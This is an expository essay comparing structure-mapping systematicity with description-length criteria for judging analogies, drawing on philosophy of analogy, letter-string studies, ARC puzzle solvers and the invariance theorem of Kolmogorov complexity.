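People's confidence could also be mistaken, so philosophers have looked for conditions under which an analogy justifies its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Peter Achinstein in which a perfect formal match provides no support. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, obey the same three laws: everything bears the relation to itself; if a bears it to b, then b bears it to a; and if a bears it to b and b to c, then a bears it to c. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

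SME would not normally match these relations, because they have different names. It would match them if a researcher named both EQUIVALENT, which would be accurate. The three laws could then add a layer of higher-order structure to each domain. This structure would count toward systematicity, although it has nothing to do with whether things gather in groups.

Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, generalises the problem. Someone who finds that one red robin's legs are longer than its beak can reasonably expect the same of other red robins. But if the robin's beak has a scratch, it would be unreasonable to expect a scratch on the next robin's beak. The two birds are equally similar in both cases, so their similarity cannot explain why one inference is good and the other bad. Davies stresses that this applies to any measure of similarity that ignores the conclusion,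 however well designed.

The structural score of a whole mapping is a measure of this kind. SME can partly avoid the objection because it also scores each candidate inference separately and its stricter rule accepts only inferences connected to the matched system. But a connection helps only if it makes the conclusion depend on the matched facts. If the description of the first robin joined the scratch to everything else with AND, the scratch would be connected but still irrelevant.

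Mathematical analogies can fail for a different reason. Schlimm (2008), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that a domain such as the real numbers has a vast number of objects but few relations. In an example from group theory, each domain has only one relation. It is easy to find a mapping that is as systematic as possible, but there are too few relations to tell the objects apart, so several different pairings are equally systematic and structure-mapping theory appears to give the wrong inference.

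### What connects the known facts to the conclusion

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that in a good scientific analogy, the feature carried over must be causally related in the base to the features already known to be shared. She also required that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation could hold in the target. The causal condition excludes Achinstein's swans and would also keep systematicity from rewarding connections that are merely logical or spatial.

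However, the condition seems too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electrical fluid produced in laboratories, including the colour of its light, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, so Franklin suggested testing whether it would also attract lightning. Nobody knew of a causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes the analogy as persuasive, because the properties occurred together so regularly. Yet the analogy would score badly on systematicity, since a list of separate properties contains almost no higher-order structure.

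Paul Bartha's *articulation model* (2010) replaces the causal condition with two broader requirements. The base must contain a clear connection, such as a cause, a proof or a statistical regularity, between the known similarities and the conclusion. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference between the base and the target in any feature the connection depends on.

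Among rectangles with the same perimeter, for example, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. On Bartha's account, one assesses this guess by listing the assumptions used in a proof of the rectangle result and checking whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions. Other similarities and differences between rectangles and boxes matter much less, however many there are.

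In a structural score, strengths in one part of a mapping can make up for weaknesses in another. A target that lacks a fact on which the conclusion depends can still score highly if it matches the base in many other connected facts, even though Bartha's requirements would block the inference. Higher-order relations remain useful because they often record the connection Bartha requires. But the conclusion depends on that particular connection, and more connections elsewhere in the mapping can't replace it.

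An analogy that meets Bartha's requirements shows only that its conclusion deserves to be taken seriously. Easwaran, reviewing *By Parallel Reasoning*, the book in which Bartha sets out the model, explains this with a choice between used cars. If a buyer is considering one car and learns of another that shares some of its relevant features and has no known relevant differences, the second car should remain an option too. It might still be worse, since the buyer knows less about it. Similarly, an analogy can show that a conclusion might be true without showing that it probably is.

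Davies and Russell wanted a condition strong enough to guarantee the conclusion. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Davies and Russell compare two cars of the same make, model, design, engine, condition and year. If one is worth $3,500, the other probably is too. If one is red, the other may not be. The difference lies in background knowledge of the form

for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

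F(x) stands for the six facts about car x, and G(x) for its value. Davies and Russell call this a determination rule, because F determines G. Someone can know the rule without knowing the value of any car. Once they learn one car's value, the rule guarantees that any car with the same six facts has the same value. No such rule links the six facts to colour.

If this is what justifies an analogy, systematicity is neither necessary nor sufficient. The six facts about a car are mostly attributes, which structure-mapping theory discards in an analogy, yet together with the rule they guarantee the conclusion. A deep system of relations doesn't guarantee the conclusion unless it determines the answer to the question. Relying on systematicity would be sound in domains where someone already knew that the matched relations determine the conclusion, but the rule would then justify the inference.

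People often use analogies because they know no such rule. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice curve their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound, now called meperidine, might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and people confirmed it. Nobody could have listed every property that determines whether a drug relieves pain. Requiring such a rule would exclude this inference, so the requirement is too strong for much of science, although it explains why some analogies are safe.

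John Norton rejects the search for a general rule and holds that each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that the moon has mountains. The inference was good because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on the earth, where sunlight reaches mountain tops first. If Norton is right, systematicity can be reliable in some subjects and unreliable in others, and we can tell which only by knowing the subject.

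The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's view gives little guidance when scientists do not yet know the underlying facts. In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared the lines in the spectrum of light from atoms to the notes of a tuning fork. They were still trying to discover whether atoms and tuning forks obeyed a common principle. An agent with two translation maps and no further evidence has the same difficulty, because it does not know which facts would justify either map.

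### The case for testable predictions

The best defence of systematicity is that when matched relations depend on each other, the mapping has consequences we can check. If a temperature difference drives heat as a pressure difference drives water, then a larger temperature difference should make heat flow faster, and the flow should stop when the temperatures are equal. Heat lost by one body should also reappear in another. A match between two isolated facts, such as the flat tops of water and coffee, leads to no further predictions.

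An incorrect mapping therefore has more chances to fail when its relations are connected, and surviving those chances is better evidence that it is correct. Suppose two mappings each start with a probability of one half. A correct mapping passes every test, while an incorrect one passes each test by luck half the time, independently of the others. After k successful tests, the probability that the mapping is correct is

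0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ᵏ).

One successful test raises the probability to about 0.67, and three raise it to about 0.89. If the connected mapping allows three tests and the unconnected mapping allows only one, the connected mapping can gain more support.

Such tests can also count against a mapping, as they did with the analogy between heat and water. Scientists who thought of heat as a fluid expected its total quantity to stay the same, as the quantity of water does when it flows, but they later found that heat is not conserved. In Hesse's view, this made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. The comparison between spectra and sound also failed, but physicists had used it to decide which patterns of frequencies to look for.

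Easwaran makes a related point about the old argument that Mars might have life because it resembles the earth. On this view, an analogy is valuable partly because of the research it leads to. In this case, it led people to ask what life on earth depends on. Scientists asked whether Mars had an atmosphere and liquid water, and found that it had both several billion years ago. They also found life in Antarctic ice and rocks, which suggested that Mars's cold was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. If life on earth began in tide pools, a more important difference may be that Mars's moons are too small to have ever produced tides.

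Purely formal matches have also been useful in physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fraser argues that analogies between classical statistical mechanics and quantum field theory helped physicists develop methods for both, despite substantial physical differences between the two subjects. This counts against the view that an analogy is worth pursuing only if there is a known physical or causal connection. It does not show how often such matches succeed, since historians are more likely to study the ones that did.

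A mapping that makes more predictions has more ways to be wrong, because a set of claims can never be more probable than the least probable claim in it. The extra predictions give a reason to believe the mapping only after they have been tested and found correct. In the two-tank example, both maps agree with every reading the agent has, so Map A has not passed any test that Map B has failed.

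## Choosing analogies by description length

Two analogies that have passed the same tests can still take different numbers of bits to write down. Some researchers have proposed choosing the one with the shortest total description, covering the base, the target and whatever links them. An efficient code describes a concept of probability P in −log₂ P bits, so each bit saved doubles the probability. The shortest description is then also the most probable one, if the probabilities behind the code are sensible.

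Most of this work uses the letter-string problems that Hofstadter and Mitchell devised for Copycat. For example, if abc becomes abd, what does iijjkk become? Replacing the last group of letters with its successor in the alphabet gives iijjll, replacing only the last letter with its successor gives iijjkl, and replacing the last letter with d gives iijjkd. All three rules turn abc into abd, so the example doesn't determine which rule to use, just as matching predictions can fail to determine which translation map to use.

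### A total in five parts

Cornuéjols and Ales-Bianchetti (1998), in *Analogy and Induction*, propose choosing the analogy that minimises

L(MS) + L(x|MS) + L(f|MS) + L(MT|MS) + L(x'|MT).

Here x is the base string abc, x' is the target string iijjkk, and f is the change from abc to abd. MS and MT are models of the base and the target, meaning ways of seeing them, such as "letters in alphabetical order". The S stands for source, another word for the base. The five terms cover:

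- L(MS): the model of the base
- L(x|MS): the details of the base string that its model leaves open, such as the first letter
- L(f|MS): the change, stated in terms of the base model
- L(MT|MS): the adjustments that turn the base model into the target model
- L(x'|MT): the details of the target string that its model leaves open

The answer adds no bits because it follows from the rest. If the adjustments replace "letter" with "pair of identical letters", they also turn "replace the last letter with its successor" into "replace the last pair with its successor", which gives iijjll.

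| Bits for | iijjll | iijjkl | iijjkd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Details of abc | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Change | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Adjustments to the model | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Details of iijjkk | 8 | 36 | 36 |
| **Total** | **35** | **67** | **68** |

Seeing iijjkk as pairs takes 5 bits of adjustments but shortens the description of the target string by 28 bits, because the string no longer has to be spelled out letter by letter.

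Cornuéjols and Ales-Bianchetti get these numbers by assigning a probability or a length to each building block in a list. Describing abc as a plain string takes 21 bits: 3 for "string", 1 for the reading direction and about 5.7 for each letter. Describing it as a sequence takes 17: 3 for "sequence", 1 for the direction, 1 for using letters as the elements, 4 for the rule that each letter is the successor of the one before, 3 for the length and 5 for starting with a. For ab, both descriptions take about 15 bits. Because stating a regularity takes bits, it shortens the description only when the string is long enough.

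People can adjust the list by hand, or a program could learn it, to represent different contexts and prior knowledge. Cornuéjols and Ales-Bianchetti concede that their calculations rest on many hunches. They also say it is unclear why a simple interpretation of two things should make an inference from one to the other more credible.

### The 1996 letter-string problems

Cornuéjols (1996), in *Analogy as Minimization of Description Length*, had already worked through the same problem with a four-part formula. It counts the differences between the two strings instead of describing each string's details separately. For iijjll, the parts are:

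| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Read abc from left to right (1), letter by letter (1), each letter the successor of the last (4), three letters long (2) | 8.00 |
| Replace the rightmost letter with its successor | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| Use pairs of identical letters instead of single letters | log₂ 26 = 4.70 |
| Start at i instead of a | log₂ 52 = 5.70 |
| **Total** | **about 20** |

Cornuéjols had no measured probabilities for these concepts, so the code gives general concepts shorter descriptions than specific ones. A single letter has a probability of 1/2 among groups of letters, and each of the 26 letters gets an equal share, so a particular letter has a probability of 1/52 and takes 5.70 bits. The 4.70 bits arise because only 26 of the 26² possible pairs repeat a letter. The scheme is not entirely consistent. In a diagram of the concepts, Cornuéjols gives each particular two-letter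 group a probability of 1/104, but there are 676 such groups, so their probabilities would add up to 6.5 and no real code could have those lengths.

Cornuéjols translated several problems into this code by hand and compared the totals with people's answers and with how often Copycat produced each answer. In every problem, abc becomes abd. People could give more than one answer.

| Target | Answer | Bits | People | Copycat |
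|---|---|---|---|---|
| iijjkk | iijjll | 20.0 | 1 of 26 | 81% |
| iijjkk | iijjkl | 23.3 | 26 of 26 | 16.5% |
| iijjkk | iijjkd | 23.4 | 2 of 26 | 0.3% |
| iijjkk | iikjkk | 22.7 | no figure | 0% |
| iijjkk | iijjkk | 29.8 | no figure | 0% |
| srqp | srqo | 16.7 | 10 of 34 | 56% |
| srqp | trqp | 16.7 | 7 of 34 | 18.6% |
| xcg | xch | 22.1 | 43 of 49 | 97.4% |
| xcg | xdg | 25.8 | 6 of 49 | 1.4% |
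| xcg | xcd | 24.8 | 4 of 49 | 1.2% |

As printed, the human figures for the first problem contradict the theory, because everyone gave iijjkl and only one person gave the answer with the shortest description. Yet Cornuéjols says the general trend agrees with human answers, and in the 1998 paper most people choose iijjll when they rank the solutions. The first two counts may be swapped in the table. In a later survey by Murena, Dessalles and Cornuéjols, *A complexity based approach for solving Hofstadter's analogies* (2017), 40 per cent of people changed the whole last group of the similar target ijjkkk and 25 per cent changed only the last letter, which makes a swap more plausible but does not prove it. The printed counts are not good evidence for or against the theory until someone compares them with Mitchell's original data.

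Copycat's answers fit the code only roughly. The description lengths of iijjkl and iijjkd differ by 0.1 bits, which should make the two answers almost equally likely, but Copycat produced iijjkl 55 times as often as iijjkd. It never produced iikjkk, although this answer has a shorter description than either.

In the second problem, the letters of srqp run backwards through the alphabet. One can still change the last letter but replace it with its predecessor, which gives srqo, or still use the successor but change the first letter, which gives trqp. Both descriptions take 16.7 bits, so description length doesn't favor either answer. The tie may reflect a real ambiguity, since people gave both answers too. Burns and Holyoak (1994), in *Competing Models of Analogy*, report that the corresponding answers for kji, which are kjh and lji, are both among people's three most common. Their version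 of ACME produced kjh without guidance, but produced lji only when they told it in advance to match the start of one string with the end of the other, or left with right.

Cornuéjols calls the comparison inconclusive and warns against relying on the absolute numbers, but still treats their differences as relative probabilities. Those differences also depend on the formula and the code, which changed between 1996 and 1998 while the problem and the two answers stayed the same. In 1996, iijjll was 3.3 bits shorter than iijjkl, which makes it about ten times as probable. In 1998, it was 32 bits shorter, which makes it more than four billion times as probable.

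### A programming language for analogies

Murena and colleagues describe strings by the programs that generate them. In their small language, "alphabet, sequence, 3" writes the first three letters of the alphabet, and adding "map, copy, 2" doubles each letter to give aabbcc. A program can also store a structure in memory and reuse it. For the analogy between abc and ijk, it can store "three letters in alphabetical order, from any starting point" and the rule for changing the last letter once, then apply both to each string. The best answer to an analogy problem is the one that allows the shortest program for all four strings.

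The number of bits needed to encode an instruction depends on its position in a list, not on how much work the instruction does. The first item takes 0 bits, the next two take 1 bit each, the next four take 2 bits each, and so on. With the order used in the paper, describing abc as the first three letters of the alphabet takes 8 bits, while spelling it out takes 10. The paper calls this order "entirely arbitrary" and suggests using experiments with people to find a better one.

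To test the theory, they gave 68 people a series of problems in which abc becomes abd. The table shows the two most common answers to some of them.

| Target | Most common answer | Bits | Second answer | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijk | ijl (93%) | 37 | ijd (2.9%) | 38 |
| bca | bcb (49%) | 42 | bda (43%) | 46 |
| kji | kjj (37%) | 43 | lji (32%) | 46 |
| ijjkkk | ijjlll (40%) | 52 | ijjkkl (25%) | 53 |
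| mrrjjj | mrrjjk (28%) | 64 | mrrkkk (19%) | 65 |
| 122333 | 122444 (40%) | 56 | 122334 (31%) | 49 |

The most common answer had the shorter description in 12 of the 14 different problems. In five of those 12, the difference was a single bit, so moving one instruction in the list could reverse the result. The size of the difference is also a poor predictor of how strongly people prefer an answer. People chose ijl and ijd at very different rates, although their descriptions differ by only one bit, and chose bcb and bda almost equally often, although theirs differ by four.

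Murena and colleagues attribute both exceptions to the language. It has no short description of 122333 and its change, and it needs a long one for xya, people's favourite answer for xyz, because the alphabet has to start again after z. Adding instructions for these cases would shorten the descriptions, but anyone who adds instructions after seeing people's answers can give almost any favourite answer a short description. An independent test would require fixing the language before the answers were known.

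People's answers also depend on what they notice. Very few saw that aababc can be split into a, ab and abc, a structure that suggests the answer aababcd. It seemed more relevant to people once they were shown it. When the survey repeated a problem, people's answers and response times changed, which suggests that they had learned from the problems in between. The model's code lengths don't change from one problem to the next.

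### Whether a known case is worth reusing

Minimising description length can produce an answer even where the analogy makes little sense, such as "abc is to hic as bfq is to what?" Murena (2022), in *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity*, therefore asks whether a base helps with a target at all. Let K stand for description length, and let a case be a problem together with its solution. A base model MS is weakly reusable for a target case if knowing it shortens the best description of that case by at least η bits:

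min [K(M) + K(case|M)] ≥ η + min [K(M|MS) + K(case|M)],

where each minimum is taken over all models M of the target. Strong reusability is more demanding. Knowing MS must save at least η bits in describing every model that would have been best for the target on its own.

MS can be weakly reusable without being strongly reusable. Suppose models M₁ and M₂ fit a target equally well and M₂ is shorter. If MS contains M₁, someone who already knows MS needs almost no further description to specify M₁, so M₁ becomes the better choice. The shortest description of a target can therefore depend on the starting base, even with the same code and target.

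Murena applies the measure to changes in the form of words, such as "play" to "played", using a simple language from earlier work with colleagues on solving word analogies. The language builds words by joining fixed and variable pieces. Murena allows only two ways to code the step from base to target. Reusing the base model exactly takes 1 bit, and describing a new model from scratch takes 1 bit plus the new model's full length. The model "add s" therefore saves all but 1 bit of its length when the target is "film" and "films", but saves nothing for "mouse" and "mice".

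The Indonesian plural orang-orang repeats the singular orang. A base model that turns a doubled word into a single one does not help describe the change from orang to orang-orang, because the code has no short way to reverse a model. Murena points out that a code with an instruction for swapping the two words would give a different result. Whether one case transfers to another therefore depends partly on which changes the designer lets the code describe briefly.

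Murena calls a base case transferable if at least one model that compresses it is reusable for the target. This is a weak condition, since that model might compress the base case only slightly. Averaging over all the models that compress the base case, with more weight for shorter descriptions, avoids this problem but may take too much computation. Both methods require the target's solution, so they can show afterwards that a base was useful but can't yet be used to choose a base when the solution is unknown.

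### A code from the study of perception

In *Solving Hofstadter's Analogies using Structural Information Theory*, Rijsdijk and Sileno (2020) describe strings using the code from Structural Information Theory, which comes from research on how people see patterns. The code captures three kinds of regularity: iteration, as in aaa; symmetry, as in abcba; and alternation, as in abac, where a comes before each of the other letters. It cannot express that b follows a in the alphabet, so they add distances between letters.

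Suppose abc becomes abd and the target is ijjkkk. Their program joins the two base strings into abcabd and compresses it as ab followed by c, then ab followed by the successor of c. It compresses the target into one i, two j's and three k's, and substitutes these for a, b and c. The successor of three k's is three l's, so the answer is ijjlll. The program tries several ways of measuring distances and substituting letters, and ranks the answers by the length of the codes that produced them.

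The length of a code is the number of symbols in it plus a weight for each regularity it uses. Rijsdijk and Sileno introduced the weights partly because the standard measure gave a single "a" the same length as a row of nine. They tried weights between 0.8 and 1.2 and settled on 0.85 for iteration, 0.9 for symmetry and 1.1 for alternation, because these ranked people's answers highest. Small changes in the weights often made little difference to the rankings, which is some evidence that the results do not depend on one exact way of measuring length. However, they tried only a narrow range of weights and kept the same three regularities.

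The program's first answer matched people's most common answer on 8 of 11 problems from the survey by Murena and colleagues. Metacat, the successor to Copycat, scored the same. On 20 new problems, which 35 people answered, the program matched the most common answer on 10 and Metacat on 6. Rijsdijk and Sileno chose the weights using both sets of problems, and they wrote the new ones with the program's abilities in mind. They treat the new set as a showcase, so the lead over Metacat is only weak evidence that the program predicts people's answers better.

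Some of the program's failures come from its description language rather than from its preference for short descriptions. If abcd becomes cdab, 80 per cent of people say that ijklmn becomes lmnijk, swapping the two halves. The program never produced this answer. It divides the longer string into unequal parts, so it can't construct lmnijk, and a preference for short descriptions can't select it.

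### Description length in the ARC puzzles

The letter-string studies compare answers that have short descriptions with the answers people most often give. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, allows a comparison with correct answers instead. In each puzzle, the solver sees example pairs of coloured grids and the first grid of a new pair, and has to produce the second. As in the letter-string problems, the solver has to find a change and apply it to a new case, but ARC puzzles usually have more than one example, and their author has fixed the answer.

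*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) describes a program that searches for the model M with the smallest L(M) + L(E|M), where E stands for the examples. Without a model, describing a grid takes the bits for its height and width plus log₂ 10 bits for each cell, since there are ten colours. A 10-by-10 grid therefore takes about 347 bits. If the model specifies that the grid is all one colour, only the size and the colour remain to be described, which takes about 19 bits. Any part of an example's second grid that the model can compute from the first adds nothing to L(E|M).

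Ferré says there is no standard way to encode the model itself. MADIL first encodes the number of symbols in the model, then which of the possible models of that size it is, and finally any constants and variables. It treats models of the same size as equally probable, so the number of bits a model needs depends on how many models of that size the language allows. If new functions double that number, every model of that size takes 1 more bit to encode, including those that do not use the new functions.

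At each step of its search, the program MADIL takes the option that shortens the description most, instead of trying many short programs. This lets it find complex models in under a minute on a single processor. Description length is thus a useful guide for the search, although MADIL solved just 7 per cent of the puzzles in the 2024 ARC Prize competition, whereas people can solve over 80 per cent.

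Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, use a neural network called CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it is solving. The idea is to find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with any content at all in the missing grid. The network turns a set of random numbers z into grids, and the length to minimise is approximately

KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy.

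The first term is the number of bits needed to specify a suitable z. It measures how far the learned distribution of z, with mean μ and spread Σ, differs from standard random noise. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the network's output so that it matches the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to either term, and the network's output for that grid is its answer.

With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the ARC evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles, on which it had not trained. An ordinary network that also learned only from the puzzle it was trying to solve got 0.75 per cent of the evaluation puzzles right. This comparison is the best evidence here that short descriptions can lead to correct answers, but the two networks also differ in design, so it does not isolate the effect of short descriptions. Liao and Gu used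 the training puzzles to help design CompressARC's architecture, which treats rotated, reflected or recoloured puzzles alike. Systems that learn from much more data do far better. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on another set of ARC puzzles in 2024.

The formula also leaves out part of the program. Liao and Gu treat the length of everything outside the two terms, including the network's design and learned weights, as constant. They also found that weighting the second term more heavily than the first worked well, so CompressARC does not minimise the plain sum of the bits.

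In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their position in the grid. During training, CompressARC removed the information from all but four of the 18 parts of z. Those four recorded where the dividing lines were and which colour belonged to each direction, as a person would also need to know. In some repeated runs, training also removed the information from one of these four parts, and CompressARC then typically failed to recover the correct answer.

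## Systematicity and description length compared

In the two-tank example, Map A and Map B have descriptions of the same length. Each model has two objects, which can be paired in only two ways, so one bit specifies either map. An agent that looks for the map with the shortest description still can't choose between them.

Description length can distinguish between the maps if the total also counts the bits needed to correct each map's errors. Cornuéjols used a total of this kind, which included the bits needed to turn one description into the other. A reader who has the new model and one of the maps can recover the old model by translating each statement of the new model back into the old terms, then correcting the result with a list of the old statements that the map failed to preserve. Each correction replaces any translated statement that contradicts it. By this measure, the better map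 needs fewer bits of corrections.

### Counting the bits

The two models use six relations, so naming a relation takes 3 bits. Naming an object, u or v, takes 1 bit. A statement about other statements needs a pointer to each of them, and because the model has six statements, each pointer also takes 3 bits. LARGER(u,v) takes 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 bits, as does any other relation between the two tanks. The CAUSE statement takes 3 bits for its name and 3 for each of its two pointers, or 9 in all.

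Map A fails to preserve LARGER, LEFT-OF and OLDER, which take 15 bits to correct. Map B fails to preserve GREATER, FLOW and CAUSE, which take 5 + 5 + 9 = 19 bits. Map A therefore needs 4 bits fewer. If each bit saved doubles the probability, Map A is sixteen times as probable as Map B.

A slightly different code reverses this result, even with the same models and maps. Suppose CAUSE is so common that it has a 2-bit name, which still leaves room for six 3-bit names. Suppose also that a pointer can refer only to one of the last two statements on the list, so it takes 1 bit. CAUSE now takes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits, and Map B's corrections take 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. Map A's still take 15, so Map B is now twice as probable as Map A.

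A third code, which lets the reader work out what follows from a general rule, favours Map B much more strongly. Both models contain the rule that a difference in level or temperature makes something flow from the higher side to the lower. Both maps preserve this rule, because it applies to any pair of tanks or bodies, whichever is higher. Under this code, Map B needs only one correction, GREATER(u,v). Once the reader knows that u is fuller, they can derive both the flow from u to v and its cause from the rule.

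| Code | Corrections for Map A | Corrections for Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit names and pointers | 15 bits | 19 bits |
| 2-bit name for CAUSE, 1-bit pointers | 15 bits | 14 bits |
| 3-bit names, with the rule's consequences left out | 15 bits | 5 bits |

The third code uses the fewest bits, and it shows that the two criteria can conflict. Map A scores higher on systematicity because the facts it preserves depend on each other. But interdependent facts contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so a good code needs few bits to restore them. LARGER, LEFT-OF and OLDER are unrelated, so they take more bits to correct but add almost nothing to the structural score.

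### Rewriting the models

The structural score depends on wording too. Suppose someone adds AND[LARGER(u,v), LEFT-OF(u,v)] to the old model and AND[LARGER(q,p), LEFT-OF(q,p)] to the new one. These statements add no information, since each model already contained both facts that AND joins. Only Map B preserves the new statement. The earlier scores of 0.91 for Map A and 0.27 for Map B used a local score of 0.01 and a multiplier of 4. With the same values, Map B now scores as follows.

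| Match in Map B | Score |
|---|---|
| AND | 0.01 |
| LARGER | 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| LEFT-OF | 0.05 |
| OLDER | 0.01 |
| u with q | 4 × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.44 |
| v with p | 0.44 |
| **Total** | **1.00** |

Map A still scores 0.91, so Map B wins. Rips objected that AND could replace CAUSE in a description without changing the description's form. Here CAUSE stays where it was, and AND joins unconnected facts into a rival system. Someone who preferred Map A could raise its score to 1.64 by joining GREATER and FLOW with another AND in both models.

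Changing a single word can also reverse the ranking. "p is hotter than q" means the same as "q is colder than p", so the new model could contain LESS(q,p) in place of GREATER(p,q), both on its own and inside the CAUSE statement. GREATER then has no identical relation to match, and CAUSE no longer matches either, because one of its arguments doesn't. Only FLOW still matches, so Map A's score falls to 0.09, a third of Map B's 0.27.

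Falkenhainer and colleagues were aware of this kind of sensitivity. They point out that RED(BlockA) and a statement that the colour of BlockA equals red are logically equivalent, but the program treats them differently. The first is an attribute, which their analogy rules ignore unless it belongs to a larger structure, while the second is a relation. They assume that a person has the information in only one of these forms at any given time. Forbus and Gentner also warn that an algorithm can perform very differently on slightly different but logically equivalent descriptions. This is reasonable as a claim about psychology, since two people who think about a situation differently may well see different analogies in it. It is more of a problem for a tie-breaker, because an agent's goal should not change when someone rewords a comparison.

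Simple versions of description length have the same problem. With 3-bit names and pointers, the extra AND statement adds 9 bits to Map A's corrections, bringing them to 24 bits, compared with 19 for Map B's. But a code can avoid this if its reader can infer that AND holds whenever both of its parts do. Correcting LARGER and LEFT-OF then corrects the AND statement too. SME can't do this because Falkenhainer and colleagues built neither rules of inference nor the meaning of logical connectives into it.

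### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The codes above were made up for one small example. In the general theory, a description is a program in a universal language, which is a language that can express any computation. Let C_U(x|y) be the length in bits of the shortest program in language U that prints x when it has y as input. Here x could be the old model and y the new model together with a map. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that

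|C_U(x|y) − C_V(x|y)| ≤ c for all x and y.

The constant depends on the two languages but not on what the programs describe. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove the result by building a universal machine. They number all possible computing machines 1, 2, 3 and so on. The universal machine reads n zeros followed by a one, then runs the rest of its input as machine n would. Any program for machine n therefore works on the universal machine with n + 1 extra bits at the front. Those bits act as an interpreter, and their number doesn't depend on the program's length. The argument works in both directions for two universal languages because each can interpret the other.

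The theorem also limits how much rewriting a model can change the length of its shortest description. If a fixed program converts one notation into another and back, that length changes by at most about the length of the program. For example, a very short program can replace GREATER(x,y) with LESS(y,x) throughout a model, whether the model contains one such statement or a million.

The constant c can still affect which map ranks first when their descriptions are close in length. Changing the language can lengthen one description by up to c bits and shorten the other by up to c, so the gap between them can change by up to 2c. The theorem guarantees that two languages rank the maps in the same order only if the gap is larger than 2c. In the two-tank example, the gaps were 4, 1 and 10 bits, far less than the length of an interpreter between two ordinary programming languages.

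One can even design a universal language around a preferred answer. Given any universal language U, we can define a new one in which the program 0 prints the preferred map and the program 1 followed by p does whatever p does in U. The new language is also universal, and nothing takes more than one bit longer to describe in it than in U. But the preferred map now has a one-bit description, and no other map can have a shorter one.

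In most applications the constant matters less as evidence accumulates. Li and Vitányi illustrate this with an urn of dice, each with its own probability of showing a six. Someone draws a die and throws it repeatedly to find out which kind it is. After a few throws, the conclusion may depend heavily on how probable each kind seemed beforehand, but many throws point to the right kind almost regardless of that assumption. More evidence doesn't help in the same way when an agent is choosing between two translation maps that match predictions equally well. Both maps assign the same probability to each sensor reading, so further readings of the same kind cannot change their relative standing, and any preference the language introduced at the start remains in full.

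Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, face a similar difficulty in psychology. They argue that a preference for simple descriptions may explain much of perception, learning and reasoning, and they accept that the choice of language changes description length by at most a constant. But many specific predictions about people concern small amounts of data, and these predictions depend on how people mentally represent what they see. They call this the representation problem. They also describe a search problem, in which people may prefer the simplest pattern they can find but miss a simpler one. An artificial agent has the search problem too, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description in every case. Li and Vitányi note that a program can get closer and closer to the true length but cannot compute how far away it still is.

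No comparable theorem is known for the structural score. The AND example rules out the most obvious candidate, a constant limit on how much an equivalent rewriting can change a mapping's score. Anyone can add any number of empty conjunctions by joining LARGER to LEFT-OF, joining the result to OLDER, and so on. Each one that Map B preserves adds at least its own local score of 0.01, so a thousand of them add at least 10. Replacing GREATER with LESS in one of the two models lowers the score by removing every match between GREATER statements and every match that depends on one, so the loss grows with the size of the models.

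Description length therefore has a better theoretical foundation, but the theorem helps little in a comparison this small. It could help more with much larger models if the gap between two maps grew with the size of the models while c stayed the same. A thousand identical pairs of tanks would not produce such a gap, because the shortest description would contain the pattern only once, along with the number of repetitions.

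### When the criteria agree

The two criteria often favour the same map, because a large shared structure can save many bits. With 3-bit names and pointers, each model takes 34 bits, so describing them separately takes 68. A reader who knows the map needs the statements it preserves only once. Map A preserves 19 bits' worth of statements, which reduces the total to 49, while Map B preserves 15 and reduces it to 53. Specifying either map takes one more bit. Adding a statement that only Map A preserves would raise that map's structural score and the number of bits it saves.

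Some evidence from psychology supports the connection between similarity and short descriptions. Chater and Vitányi cite experiments in which people's judgements of how similar two things were depended on how simple a change would turn one into the other. An analogy with a large matching structure usually needs only a simple change, since most of the structure can stay the same.

The two criteria can favor different maps because the structural score gives depth more weight, relative to isolated relations, than description length does. An isolated relation between the two objects adds 0.09 to the structural score, and CAUSE adds 0.73, about eight times as much. In the first code, CAUSE saves 9 bits and an isolated relation saves 5, so CAUSE saves less than twice as much. In the second code, CAUSE saves less than one isolated relation does, and in the third it saves nothing, because the reader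 can infer it. Under the first code, Map B therefore needs only one more isolated relation to win, since that relation would raise Map A's corrections from 15 bits to 20 and leave Map B's at 19. Under the structural score, Map B would need eight more.

The difference grows with each level of nesting. Another relation above CAUSE would add a fixed number of bits for its name and pointers, but trickle-down scoring would also raise the scores of all the matches below it. According to Gentner and Forbus, SME is meant to score deeper structures higher than shallower ones, even when both contain the same number of statements.

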